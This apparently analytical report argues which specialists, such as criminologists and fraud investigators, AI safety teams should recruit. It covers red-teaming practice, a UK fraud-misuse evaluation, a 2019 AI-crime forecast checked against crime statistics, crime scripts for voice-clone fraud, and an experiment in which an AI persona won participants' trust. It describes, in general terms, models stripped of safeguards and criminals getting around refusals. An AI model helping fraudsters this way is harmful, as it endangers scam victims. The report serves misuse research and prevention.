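# Which specialists in human misbehavior AI safety teams should recruit, and why

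## How AI companies look for misuse today

People misuse an AI system when they use it to harm others or themselves. For example, a scammer might have a chatbot write love letters to strangers in order to ask them for money a month later. A chatbot that gives an honest patient the wrong dose also does harm, but that isn't misuse. The company's problem is simpler in one respect, because the patient won't keep changing the question to get around its safeguards.

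The large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), all employ people to look for misuse. Those who test the models come mainly from machine learning and computer security. In this report, a "specialist" is someone whose expertise is in a kind of human misbehavior rather than in AI, such as a criminologist, a fraud investigator or a child protection worker. Whether a safety team should recruit specialists, and which ones, depends on what they would notice that the current staff do not.

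How broadly misuse is defined affects which specialists seem worth hiring. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, limited its 2024 draft guidance on misuse to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception, and sexual images of children or of adults who had not consented. CDT and Data & Society, two American non-profits that work on technology policy, objected that the draft left out bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's confident invention of facts), all of which a malicious user can exploit. Hallucination is a poor fit for the term "misuse", since models invent facts without anyone wanting them to. The groups' other argument also applies to the draft's shorter list. Even a harm that looks technical, such as a chemical attack, starts with people who have motives and limited means, so the groups wanted developers to bring in social scientists and experts on each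 harm for both planning and testing.

### From threat model to closed account

Work on misuse begins with a threat model, a statement of who might misuse a system, for what purpose and by what steps. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) list several ways to develop one: ask experts in different fields, study past incidents, consult published catalogs of risks, consider policymakers' concerns, or borrow methods for finding weak points in other high-risk systems. They also concede that an assessment can cover only the threats somebody has thought of. This limits all later work, including testing, which covers only the misuses already identified.

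Who writes the threat model varies. In its job advertisement *Safeguards Policy Analyst, Fraud & Scams*, Anthropic seeks someone with a background in fraud or financial crime to write detailed threat models and turn them into rules. So specialists may already be writing threat models in at least one field.

AI companies also test their systems before release. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm so that its makers can fix the fault. Testers tend to confuse two questions that Goldstein and Sastry separate: whether a system can do a harmful thing at all, and how well it does it compared with the means an offender already has. Engineers do much of this work. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* describes a job in which the same person builds the tests, attacks the model, and designs and deploys the defenses. Some tests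 also need legal permission. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that new British legislation will let authorized organizations check, under strict conditions, whether a model can produce such material.

After releasing the model, the company relies on safety filters, which are programs that label text or images as harmful so that it can block or review them. Software engineers build these systems. In a posting for such engineers, Anthropic describes monitoring systems that pass suspicious activity to analysts, who review it by hand. The fraud policy analyst also writes the guidelines behind the filter and helps decide how to balance precision (the share of flagged cases that really are harmful) against recall (the share of harmful cases that the filter flags). A filter strict enough to catch nearly every scammer's love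 letter will also produce some false positives (harmless cases flagged as harmful), such as sincere love letters.

The last stage is the investigation of accounts. This work belongs to trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse by users of online platforms, and it is much older than chatbots. Investigators work out what a user was doing, close the account if necessary, and sometimes notify the authorities. The job described in OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist*, for example, includes looking for signs of grooming and preparing reports for the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Engineers also support this work. The job described in OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator* includes building tools that let specialized investigators handle more cases than they could alone.

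### What a red teamer does, and what software does

An ML red teamer is a tester whose main expertise is in machine learning or computer security. The minimum qualifications in Google DeepMind's job listing *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) are typical. Applicants need a degree in computer science or information security, or equivalent experience, and five years in red teaming, offensive security or adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs that make models fail).

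Suppose a company sells a homework tutor and has instructed it to coach pupils but never to write their essays. An ML red teamer tries one request after another until the tutor produces an essay, then reports the successful request to the engineers. In automated red teaming, software does this job, usually by having AI models write and score the attacks. An attacking model writes several thousand requests, the tutor answers them, and a grading model scores how close each answer comes to a finished essay. The attacking model then bases its next batch on the highest-scoring requests. Goldstein and Sastry are optimistic about this approach, partly because judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and partly because the attacking model improves as AI models do.

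A teacher might tell the company that a pupil in a hurry often doesn't need a new essay, just a classmate's old one with the wording changed. The tutor would help with the rewording as "feedback on a draft" without breaking any rule. Ten thousand more attempts to extract an essay would not reveal this problem, because the software tests only for misuse in the threat model, and this kind is missing from it.

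The tutor example is hypothetical, but Goldstein and Sastry describe the same weakness in real teams. Employees know the system best and may well be the most effective testers of it. They may also lack expertise in certain threats, fall into groupthink or run out of time, and they have a reason to play down risks if they believe their employer is eager to release the product. Outside testers bring a wider range of knowledge and are less influenced by company habits, though a non-disclosure agreement may prevent them from sharing what they find.

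### Seven professions

Criminologists study how crimes happen and what deters offenders. One of their tools is the crime script, a step-by-step account of how offenders carry out a type of crime, which shows where someone could stop them. Criminologists can use it to judge whether a chatbot's answer solves a problem that real offenders have. Fraud investigators know the middle weeks of a scam, when nothing illegal seems to happen and the victim gradually stops listening to relatives. Youth workers know particular teenagers, or at least a particular neighborhood, and can tell a threat from a song lyric or from grief. Some youth workers are lived-experience experts, who know a harm because they were part of it or close to it. Child-protection specialists know how an adult wins a child's confidence and how a thirteen-year-old writes when she is holding something back.

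Game designers spend their careers watching players score points in ways nobody intended, and they know how to make thousands of strangers want to try, though few people would call their subject misbehavior. Crowd psychologists study how people behave in front of one another, including how a joke turns into a contest and why someone who would never have started it joins in. Threat assessors judge whether a given person is moving toward violence. They know that most people who make threats never act on them and that some attackers never threatened anyone, so they can't judge much from a message alone.

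A model tester can be excellent at the job and know none of this.

### Who already employs them

Specialists have an established place in one government laboratory, Britain's AI Security Institute. Britain announced it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). In February 2025 the government renamed it and gave it a criminal misuse team that works with the Home office, the interior ministry (ADS, *UK AI Security Institute established*). The institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes the team's methods. Staff identify the steps of a crime at which AI could help most, drawing on serious-crime experts elsewhere in government, and analyze anonymized usage data for signs of misuse. They also run red-teaming sessions in which subject experts play criminals, then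 use the findings to design automated tests. This seems a sensible way to divide the work, because software can repeat a specialist's idea at scale.

The institute has published one such test in detail. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested how much useful information a chatbot gives a fraudster over a long conversation. With advice from law enforcement and policy experts, they chose three crimes: romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. They divided each crime into six stages, from planning and researching the target to avoiding detection and reaching more victims, which comes close to a crime script. The three types of offender were an individual without technical skill, an individual with it, and an organized group. For each combination of crime and offender, they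 wrote two prompts per stage, each in two versions, one that stated the criminal purpose and one that did not. This made 216 prompts in all. The outside experts checked the scenarios and helped to write the six-point grading scales.

The rest of the work was automated. The team ran 20,088 evaluations of fourteen models in various set-ups, and another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. The team compared its grades with those of human experts, using a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. On how ready an answer was for use in a crime, GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts was 0.72, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.85. On how much an answer improved on a web search, the figures were 0.79 and 0.76, so GPT-4.1 did as well as a person here.

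Of the answers, 88.5% were refusals or generic information of little use to a criminal. About 5.6% contained material that was ready to use or better, and the share rose to 22.5% for models retrained to remove their safeguards. These figures probably underestimate what a determined fraudster gets today. The prompts were fixed in advance, so they couldn't be adapted to each answer as a real offender's would be. Mai and colleagues also attribute the near absence of top scores to the models' limited ability to carry out tasks alone, and models have become much better at this since.

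Among the companies, Anthropic has advertised most conspicuously. In *Help wanted* (2026), published in July, Axios counted 32 openings there for people to prevent harms ranging from nuclear weapons to financial scams, with pay in the middle to upper $200,000s. A spokesperson told Axios that the company regularly hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems before release. The postings focus more on the later stages. In *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Fraud & Scams* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it handles this work "reactively and in fragments", with no single owner. Yet much of the job is to protect Anthropic's own revenue from stolen cards, disputed charges and abuse of free credits. Candidates must have experience with payment fraud, while knowledge of impersonation and other scams against third parties is only preferred. Similarly, Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement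 Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) requires experience with child-safety cases in content moderation or similar work, but deep expertise in child protection is optional. Anthropic has also advertised for analysts of trafficking, sextortion and harassment (*Safeguards Analyst, Human Exploitation & Abuse*) and for people with a background in areas such as counterterrorism (*Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Violence & Extremism*).

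OpenAI asks for the most experience with dangerous people. For its *Abuse Investigator* post, which covers violence and terrorism, it wants at least twelve years of tracking threats or handling cases, and it accepts backgrounds in threat assessment, psychology and licensed social work as well as police work. The post pays $288,000 to $425,000. The child-safety post pays roughly half that and does not require engineering. The *Fraud & Risk Analyst* mostly checks that customers are who they claim to be. OpenAI also consults outside specialists through an advisory council.

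The public record is thinner for the other three companies. SpaceXAI, which runs the chatbot Grok and the social network X, is seeking a *Senior Analyst, Safety Operations (Child Safety)* with at least three years in online child safety, criminal investigation or similar work. It also wants the analyst to have expertise in improving language models, and offers $43.75 to $62.50 an hour, or about $91,000 to $130,000 for a full-time year. Meta is seeking a *Security Engineer, Investigator* to investigate abuse on its generative AI products. The job requires scripting skills, and knowledge of fraud or child safety is a bonus. Meta's more specialized post, *Investigations Analyst, Child Safety* (2026), covers its platforms in general.

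Google DeepMind does not appear to have advertised publicly for any of the seven professions. Its *Red Teaming Lead, Responsibility* describes a lead who works with outside testers and specialist groups. Google writes in its *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) that "internal and external experts" help develop its policies, but that phrase does not specify their professions.

Fraud investigators, child-protection specialists and threat assessors can find work at AI companies, mostly in enforcement after a model is released. Criminologists, youth workers, game designers and crowd psychologists would have trouble finding a job posting that names their profession.

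### What counts as a case

A job advertisement shows what an employer wants, not what the new employee will find. Evidence of what specialists find has to come from cases, and a case counts fully only if it meets three conditions. First, a specialist found a failure, either in a system or in the way a company checks it. Second, insiders had the chance to find it, because they had access to the same system or the same warning signs, and time to act on them. Third, someone documented the finding in enough detail for others to check it.

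Cases most often fall short on the condition about insiders. If a fraud investigator spots a flaw that the engineers had no chance to look for, that does not show the engineers would have missed it. Documentation matters because people in every profession tell good stories about their own insight. A case that meets only two of the conditions is still evidence, but weaker, and experiments that give specialists and ML red teamers the same task are better evidence than any single case. The study by Mai and colleagues is careful but does not fully meet this standard, because law enforcement and policy experts helped build the test from the start. There was no earlier version, built without them, in which anyone could have missed something.

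## Criminologists and a 2019 forecast of AI crime

A threat model covers only the misuses that somebody has thought of, so a specialist might help a safety team draw up a better list. The Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London studies how new technology creates openings for offenders. In February 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT, it helped bring 31 people together for two days to rank the crimes that AI might make possible within 15 years. Fourteen were academics from computer science, public policy and crime science, a relative of criminology concerned mainly with preventing crimes. Seven came from companies in fields such as AI, finance and retail, and ten from police, defense and government. The 15-year period ends in 2034, so any assessment of the forecast today comes about halfway through.

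### How the delegates ranked the crimes

Before the workshop, the organizers collected examples of AI crime from academic papers, the news and fiction. At the workshop, they briefed the delegates on the technology and presented possible crimes under four themes: prediction, fake content, snooping and biometrics, and autonomous machines. The delegates then split into six groups, each mixing people from academia, government and industry, to rate these crimes and any others they came up with.

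Each group filled in four grids: harm, criminal profit, achievability and difficulty of defeat. "Profit" meant success on the offender's own terms, so for a terrorist it included terror. Each grid had 16 squares in seven columns, with one square in each outer column and four in the middle one. The delegates wrote the crimes on sticky notes and put the worst furthest to the right. This layout makes people pick out the few extreme cases and saves them from long arguments about the middle. It also makes every rating relative, so one crime would have to go in the mildest column even if all 16 were terrible.

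The organizers scored the columns from −3 to +3 and averaged the groups' scores. They rescaled the results so that each of the four measures had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then combined them:

severity = min[achievability + difficulty of defeat, harm + profit]

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed, and the second for how much it would matter if it did. The formula takes the smaller of the two, so a crime ranks high only if both sums are high.

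Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fake phone call from a relative scores 1.0 for achievability, 0.8 for difficulty of defeat, 0.5 for harm and 0.7 for profit. The first two scores add up to 1.8 and the last two to 1.2. Severity is the smaller sum, so the call's severity is 1.2. A plot to crash a country's stock market scores −1.5 for achievability, 0.3 for difficulty of defeat, 2.1 for harm and 2.2 for profit. Its sums are −1.2 and 4.3, so its severity is −1.2. If the organizers had added up all four scores, the plot would have ranked slightly higher than the call, at 3.1 to 3.0, even though hardly anyone could carry it out.

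The formula doesn't remove this problem entirely, because a high score can still make up for a low one within each pair. The delegates expected ordinary barriers and traffic restrictions to stop driverless cars used as weapons, but that crime still ranked in the top six, helped by a high score for achievability. The organizers admitted that they did not know how to weight the four measures and called the results only broadly indicative.

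### The ranking

The published results give a total of 18 crimes but describe 20, all of which appear below. UCL's press release, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), also gives the number as 20, as does *AI enabled future crime*, by Greatrix, a member of the university's policy staff. The organizers sorted the crimes into eight levels, then grouped them as high, medium and low.

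| Level | Crime | What the delegates thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| High | Fake audio and video of real people | High on all four measures, and the greatest concern overall |
| High | Driverless vehicles as weapons | Achievable and harmful, but fairly easy to stop |
| High | Tailored phishing (deceptive messages written for one particular person) | Profitable and hard to stop |
| High | Disruption of AI-controlled systems | Very harmful, but requires detailed knowledge of the system |
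| High | Large-scale blackmail | Profitable, with victims reluctant to come forward |
| High | AI-written fake news | Harmful and hard to stop, with little money in it |
| Medium | Military robots in criminal hands | Very harmful, though secrecy made this a guess |
| Medium | Snake oil (fraudulent "AI" products) | Very easy to do, but education and checks should defeat it |
| Medium | Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | Harmful, but trusted data is hard to alter |
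| Medium | Cyberattacks that learn as they go | Harmful and profitable, perhaps not achievable |
| Medium | Autonomous attack drones | Harmful, but physical barriers often help |
| Medium | Online eviction (cutting someone off from essential services) | Little profit in itself |
| Medium | Tricking face recognition | Mostly small crimes |
| Medium | Market bombing (sabotage through automated trading) | Harmful and profitable, but extremely difficult |
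| Low | Bias exploitation (for example, gaming search rankings) | Already widespread and often legal |
| Low | Burglar bots (small robots sent in through a letterbox) | A letterbox cage stops them |
| Low | Evading AI detection | Little harm, and doubtful that it would work |
| Low | AI-written fake reviews | Small and local |
| Low | AI-assisted stalking | Terrible for the victim, but one victim at a time |
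| Low | Forgery of art or music | The least worrying of all |

### The forecast against the crime figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is a good place to check the forecast. It compiles the public's complaints about internet crime and, for the first time, tags those that involve AI. Of 1,008,597 complaints, 22,364 (2.2%) were tagged, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The FBI believes many victims don't realize how far AI was involved, so the true share is probably higher.

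The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). But its estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have applied one multiplier to everything. If so, its estimate is not evidence that AI accounts for a larger share of online crime than the FBI's figures imply.

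The delegates ranked fake audio and video first, and criminals now use such fakes, in one case almost exactly as predicted. The delegates imagined a criminal posing as someone's child on a video call to an elderly parent. The FBI now reports "distress" scams, in which a caller uses voice-cloning software to imitate a relative and claims to be in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these scams in 2025.

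The delegates were less accurate about who would be defrauded. They expected impersonation for money to work best against individuals, not institutions. Yet Lawal and Jones, in *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, describe a Hong Kong case in which a company employee transferred $25 million after a video call with senior executives who were all fake. The loss was about five times what American victims of distress scams reported losing in the whole year. Europol's *IOCTA 2026*, the EU police agency's yearly assessment of cybercrime, also describes AI-assisted impersonation of bank helpdesks and police officers.

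Still, most criminals who pose as someone's boss don't seem to use AI. American businesses reported losing about $3 billion in 2025 to business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as someone such as an executive to obtain a payment. The FBI links only about 1% of those losses to AI.

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%. The scammers use fake videos of celebrities and company heads as endorsements, and chatbots let them hold thousands of different conversations at once. The delegates foresaw the fake videos, but their list had no category for investment fraud or romance scams, including the long deceptions that criminals now run from scam compounds in Southeast Asia.

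The forecast of tailored phishing is probably right, but its accuracy is almost impossible to measure. Europol finds that generative AI has made fraudsters better at personalizing their approaches. The FBI tagged only 803 of 191,561 phishing complaints as AI-related, which isn't surprising, since the recipient of a well-written email can rarely tell whether the sender used AI.

The delegates were right to expect blackmail but mostly wrong about the method. They pictured software combing through emails and browser histories for secrets. They also knew of sextortion, blackmail with sexual images, in the crude form where the sender only pretends to have a video, but the organizers suspected that few people fell for it. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion. Typically the offender poses as someone the victim's age and obtains a real picture, though Lawal and Jones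 also describe offenders who fake one from an innocent photo. Only 1,764 of the FBI's 89,129 extortion complaints mention AI. In Britain, sextortion reports from minors had passed the 2025 total by October 2026, and 95% involved boys, according to *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that tracks down child sexual abuse images online. The delegates did foresee that this crime would be hard to stop because victims are too ashamed to come forward.

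Nobody seems to have used a driverless car as a weapon, although driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. The delegates reasoned that with such cars, terrorists wouldn't have to recruit drivers. But an attacker who is willing to drive doesn't need a driverless car, and there have been plenty of such attackers. The FBI has no crime category for disrupting AI-controlled systems or for fake news, most of which is legal, so its figures can't show whether either forecast was right.

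Two of the lower rankings look too low. The delegates doubted that anyone could build cyberattacks that learn as they go. Europol now reports that ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, are adding AI features to attract customers. It also expects the threat to reach "unprecedented levels" as AI agents carry out parts of a fraud by themselves.

The FBI, which counts stalking and harassment together, tagged 3.5% of those complaints as AI-related, compared with 2% of extortion complaints and 0.4% of phishing complaints. This may be partly because people notice a faked picture of themselves more readily than a machine-written email.

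### What the list left out

None of the 20 categories covers sexual images of children, or of adults who did not consent to them. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up 14% in a year. IWF analysts found 3,440 videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). They assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with roughly 4,500 in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

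These are counts of what analysts found, so they would rise if the analysts looked harder. But children are reporting more cases too. A British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of the images may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

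Good counts are harder to find for adults, but the sexualized images users made with Grok leave little doubt that the problem is large.

This omission is hard to put down to bad luck, because the word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user who posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces in 2017, more than a year before the workshop. The delegates ranked fake video first, but the uses they had in mind were fraud, access to secure systems and political deception.

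One likely cause is that they ranked crimes lower when each case had a single victim. They marked stalking down for this reason, and Greatrix repeats the argument that it "could not operate at scale". The organizers noticed that, across the whole ranking, severe harm to one person usually came below milder harm to many. This reasoning confuses the number of victims in each crime with the number of crimes. A program that makes a fake nude of a girl from one photo harms one person at a time, but boys at any school can download it.

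The guest list may also have mattered. The organizers named about a dozen of the bodies that sent delegates, including the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and the British Retail Consortium. None was a child-protection charity, but one was the National Crime Agency, which pursues child abusers, so someone in the room may well have known about the danger. The organizers kept no systematic record of the discussions, so it's now impossible to tell whether anyone raised it.

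### The criminologist's tools

Criminologists have at least three tools for analyzing crime that a safety team could use, all older than the modern internet.

In 1979, Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, in which a crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is around. They used it to explain why burglary in America rose during the prosperous 1960s, without assuming that people had become less moral. More women went out to work, so more homes stood empty during the day, and televisions had become light enough to carry off.

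The theory fits the sexual images missing from the forecast rather well. There have always been people who want sexual pictures of children and classmates who want to humiliate someone. By 2019 nearly every teenager had put photos online. Image generators removed the need to go near the child, which left parents and teachers few chances to notice. Although this is easier to say in 2026, a criminologist who applied the theory's three elements to fake video might have quickly predicted sexual images.

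Situational prevention, which the British criminologist Ronald Clarke developed from around 1980, changes the circumstances of a crime without trying to reform the offender. Its methods fall into five groups: making the crime harder, riskier, or less rewarding, removing provocations, and removing excuses. The standard objection is displacement, that offenders go elsewhere. Steering locks are the classic example. West Germany required them on all cars in the early 1960s, and car theft fell. Britain later required them only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones.

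AI companies' situation is closer to the British one. A fraudster can try another chatbot if one refuses, and Europol describes a dark-web trade in language models without safeguards. It also finds that criminals often still use public models by getting around their safeguards. So refusals by the large companies make fraud harder, though perhaps not by much.

The third tool, the crime script, dates from 1994, when Derek Cornish borrowed the idea from psychology. Psychologists use "script" for the sequence of events that people expect in a familiar situation, such as a meal in a restaurant. Cornish divided crimes into stages, including the dull ones before and after the offense, because offenders are often easiest to stop then.

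Some criminologists think the old framework is not enough. *The New Actor* treats AI as a fourth participant in crime, alongside the offender, the victim and the justice system, on the grounds that it can play several roles and is more than an extension of someone's will. That view may become important as AI agents take over more of the work. The old framework still works well enough for today's voice-clone fraud, because a person decides whom to rob and collects the money.

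### A crime script for voice-clone fraud

The script below follows a distress scam. Mai and colleagues used six stages for their fraud tests, and six are enough here too.

| Stage | What the offender needs | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Phone lines and accounts that don't lead back to him | Phone companies, by restricting bulk sales of SIM cards; police, by seizing equipment |
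| Choosing a victim | Some knowledge of a family | Families and social networks, by limiting what strangers can see |
| Copying the voice | A recording and a cloning tool | The company that offers the tool, by requiring the speaker's consent |
| Making the call | A believable number and an emergency | Phone companies, by blocking false caller IDs; the victim, by hanging up and calling the relative back |
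| Getting paid | A victim who pays before checking | Banks, by delaying unusual payments and asking about them |
| Cashing out | An account or exchange that asks few questions | Online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, by checking their customers |

Europol's evidence suggests that the first stage is a weak point. Much online fraud depends on SIM boxes, devices that hold hundreds of SIM cards and hide where calls and messages come from. Somebody has to buy the cards in bulk and carry them across borders, and police can intercept the cards on the way. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians whose network ran at least 1,200 of these devices with 40,000 cards. Its customers had used the service to open more than 49 million online accounts. At the end of the script, Europol finds that fraudsters exploit how quickly new online-only banks accept customers.

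The call works because the victim is frightened and in a hurry. The FBI's slogan "Take a Beat" therefore urges people to resist pressure and pause before they act. The bureau repeated the slogan in the release behind Banner Press' *Cryptocurrency and AI scams bilk Americans of billions* (2026). But people have to follow this advice when they are least able to think, so a bank that holds the payment for a few hours is probably a better safeguard.

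From the third stage, an AI company learns whose voices to protect. An ML red teamer testing a cloning tool might well start with presidents and film stars, because a fake president makes headlines. But a distress scammer needs the voice of a grandson unknown outside his family. A consent check might protect him, but a list of blocked celebrities would not.

A company without a voice product also needs to test for phone fraud. Europol reports that criminals use AI to write scripts for call-center staff, and use voice bots to pick out promising victims before a human takes over. The company's tests should cover both uses.

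The script also shows that an AI company controls little of this crime, since five of the six stages fall mainly to phone companies, social networks, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, police and families. A staff criminologist might reasonably conclude that the company should spend less on further refusal training and more on passing warning signs to banks. A proper script would need case files and interviews with offenders, while this one rests only on general descriptions from Europol and the FBI. Still, a safety team could write a first version in an afternoon and have a fraud investigator correct it.

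### How much credit criminologists deserve

The details of the 2019 forecast don't support counting it as a success for criminology, even though a crime research center paid for it and the top choice came true. The first author of the published study, Matthew Caldwell, works in UCL's computer science department, according to Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime*. The crime specialist quoted there, Shane Johnson, directs the center that funded the work. The organizers chose the four measures, gave the technical briefings, supplied most of the crimes, merged those that overlapped and devised the formula. The delegates contributed their judgment and some extra crimes. The published account omits which crimes they added and how many of the 14 academics were crime scientists.

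AI insiders hadn't missed much, either. In February 2018, a year before the workshop, Miles Brundage and colleagues, many of whom worked on AI or AI policy, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It warned of automated phishing, imitated voices, fake video, and drones and self-driving cars used as weapons. The UCL organizers drew on that work. The largest gap in the UCL list is sexual images, which a specialist in human misbehavior should have thought to include, but the workshop left them out even though police and crime scientists attended.

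The workshop is a weak argument for hiring criminologists. It is well documented, but it offers no example of a failure that specialists caught and insiders overlooked. The crime script is a better argument, because it gives engineers specific things to test and shows them which parts of a crime they can't affect. We still don't know whether criminologists also forecast better than engineers. Testing that would have required giving the same briefing to separate tables of criminologists and computer scientists and comparing their lists, but UCL deliberately mixed the tables.

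## Fraud investigators and the romance scams that filters missed

The delegates of 2019 had no category for romance baiting, in which a stranger spends weeks becoming someone's friend or romantic partner and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run this fraud, commonly called "pig butchering", from compounds in Southeast Asia, and they have trafficked many of the people who write the messages.

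In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed people who had worked in scam compounds, tested whether a chatbot could do the same job, and ran commercial safety filters over scam conversations. They presented the work at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference. The interviews affected what the researchers thought a filter would have to detect, so the study is relevant to what fraud expertise could add to a safety team.

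### Inside the compounds

All seven authors work at universities, not in fraud investigation. Three are at a cybersecurity center at Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham in India, and two are at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. The other two, Ling Li of Ca' Foscari University of Venice and Ivan Franceschini of the University of Melbourne, had already published research on the scam compounds as an industry and probably provided much of the access to insiders. A fraud investigator would know many of the same things from case files and victims, but the study is only indirect evidence for hiring one.

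Between 2022 and 2025 the team interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. The insiders were 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 senior people, including team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers reached insiders through non-profits, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and found the victims through a Chinese peer-support group. They interviewed only people who were physically safe and stable enough to take part. For safety, they took notes instead of recording the interviews. Two researchers independently sorted a sample of the interviews by theme, and their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

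Most of the 115 are unusual among lived-experience experts because they did harm under duress. The way the team found them probably skews the sample toward people who were coerced and got out. Outsiders can't check the interviews, because the team is withholding the transcripts to protect the people in them. Still, some of what the insiders described also appears in the AI companies' own investigations, discussed below.

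Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker, and illustrate them with genuine messages from victims' phones. In the Hook, "Nicole" asks whether she has reached Mary's number, then apologizes so nicely that the victim answers. Over the first few conversations, the worker collects the victim's job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team decides whether to continue. Workers drop people who have little money or keep expressing doubts, and move the promising ones to an encrypted app, away from the safeguards of the dating site or social network.

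The Line lasts for weeks or months. The worker reminds the victim to have lunch on time, asks what his dream is and says they hope he will turn out to be "Mr. Right". Now and then the worker mentions a good investment or an expensive watch. Once the victim trusts the worker, a senior colleague takes over for the Sinker. A fake trading platform shows the victim large gains and lets him withdraw a little money, which persuades him to put in more. When he tries to take out the rest, the scammers invent fees. One victim wrote that he had deposited 80,000 in a digital currency pegged to the dollar but couldn't afford the last 40,000.

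In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87%, or about 260 people, worked only on the Hook and the Line, which meant holding scripted, friendly conversations. The other 13% handled the Sinker, management, money laundering and the technical systems. Trafficking victims sketched floor plans, and staff from the personnel office confirmed the numbers. The study's summary presents 87% as the share of scam labor in general, which one division can't establish, but whether the true share is 70% or 90% matters little for a safety team. Splitting the work this way seems common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers.

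From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to polish rough drafts, translate messages into languages they didn't speak, and write replies to victims' messages. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Nobody described a fully automated scam. The main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model by the message.

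### A week with two strangers

To test whether a model could do the workers' job, the team recruited 36 volunteers from around Gressel's university. Four took part in a pilot and 32 entered the main study, but ten of the 32 withdrew. The 22 who finished came from 12 countries, and most had a degree. For seven days, each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they thought were people, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each.

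One partner was a person. The other was a program that used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in support and extra software to add pauses, small typing errors and a bedtime. Both partners followed a week-long plan drawn from scammers' playbooks, but with friendship instead of romance. On the fourth day, for example, the AI partner claimed to have a fever to win sympathy. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

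In questionnaires afterwards, participants gave the AI partner higher trust scores on average (p = 0.007). If people in general trusted the two partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear in about seven experiments out of a thousand. The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). The AI partner also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and on a scale of trust in online settings (p = 0.085), but neither gap met the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

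A sample of 22 can support a result like this because each person rated both partners, which limits the effect of some people being more trusting than others. But the sample can't show how large the gap would be in the wider public, let alone among the lonely people scammers look for.

The results for the app are weaker. The AI partner persuaded 46% of participants (ten people) to install it, and the human partner persuaded 18% (four people). Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value. Whether it meets the usual 5% threshold depends on how many of those four also complied with the AI. If all four did, six people complied only with the AI and nobody complied only with the human. A split at least that uneven has a probability of about 3% if the partners were equally persuasive. If only one of the four refused the AI, the split is seven to one and the probability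 rises to about 7%.

The comparison was also uneven in ways that more participants wouldn't fix. The AI partner recommended a productivity app, which it had talked about helping a friend improve since the fifth day, while the human partner recommended a puzzle app. The human partners came from the university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular work, whereas real scammers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner, perhaps partly because it had more time to chat. That availability would also help a scam syndicate, but it doesn't show that the AI was better at winning trust.

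Finally, both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had good reason to think the app was safe, and they lost nothing by installing it. The trial supports the modest conclusion that an AI model from early 2025 could pass for a friend for a week and win at least as much trust as a lightly trained amateur. That is already worrying because the syndicates staff the Hook and the Line with beginners, and models have improved a great deal since then.

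### What the filters flagged

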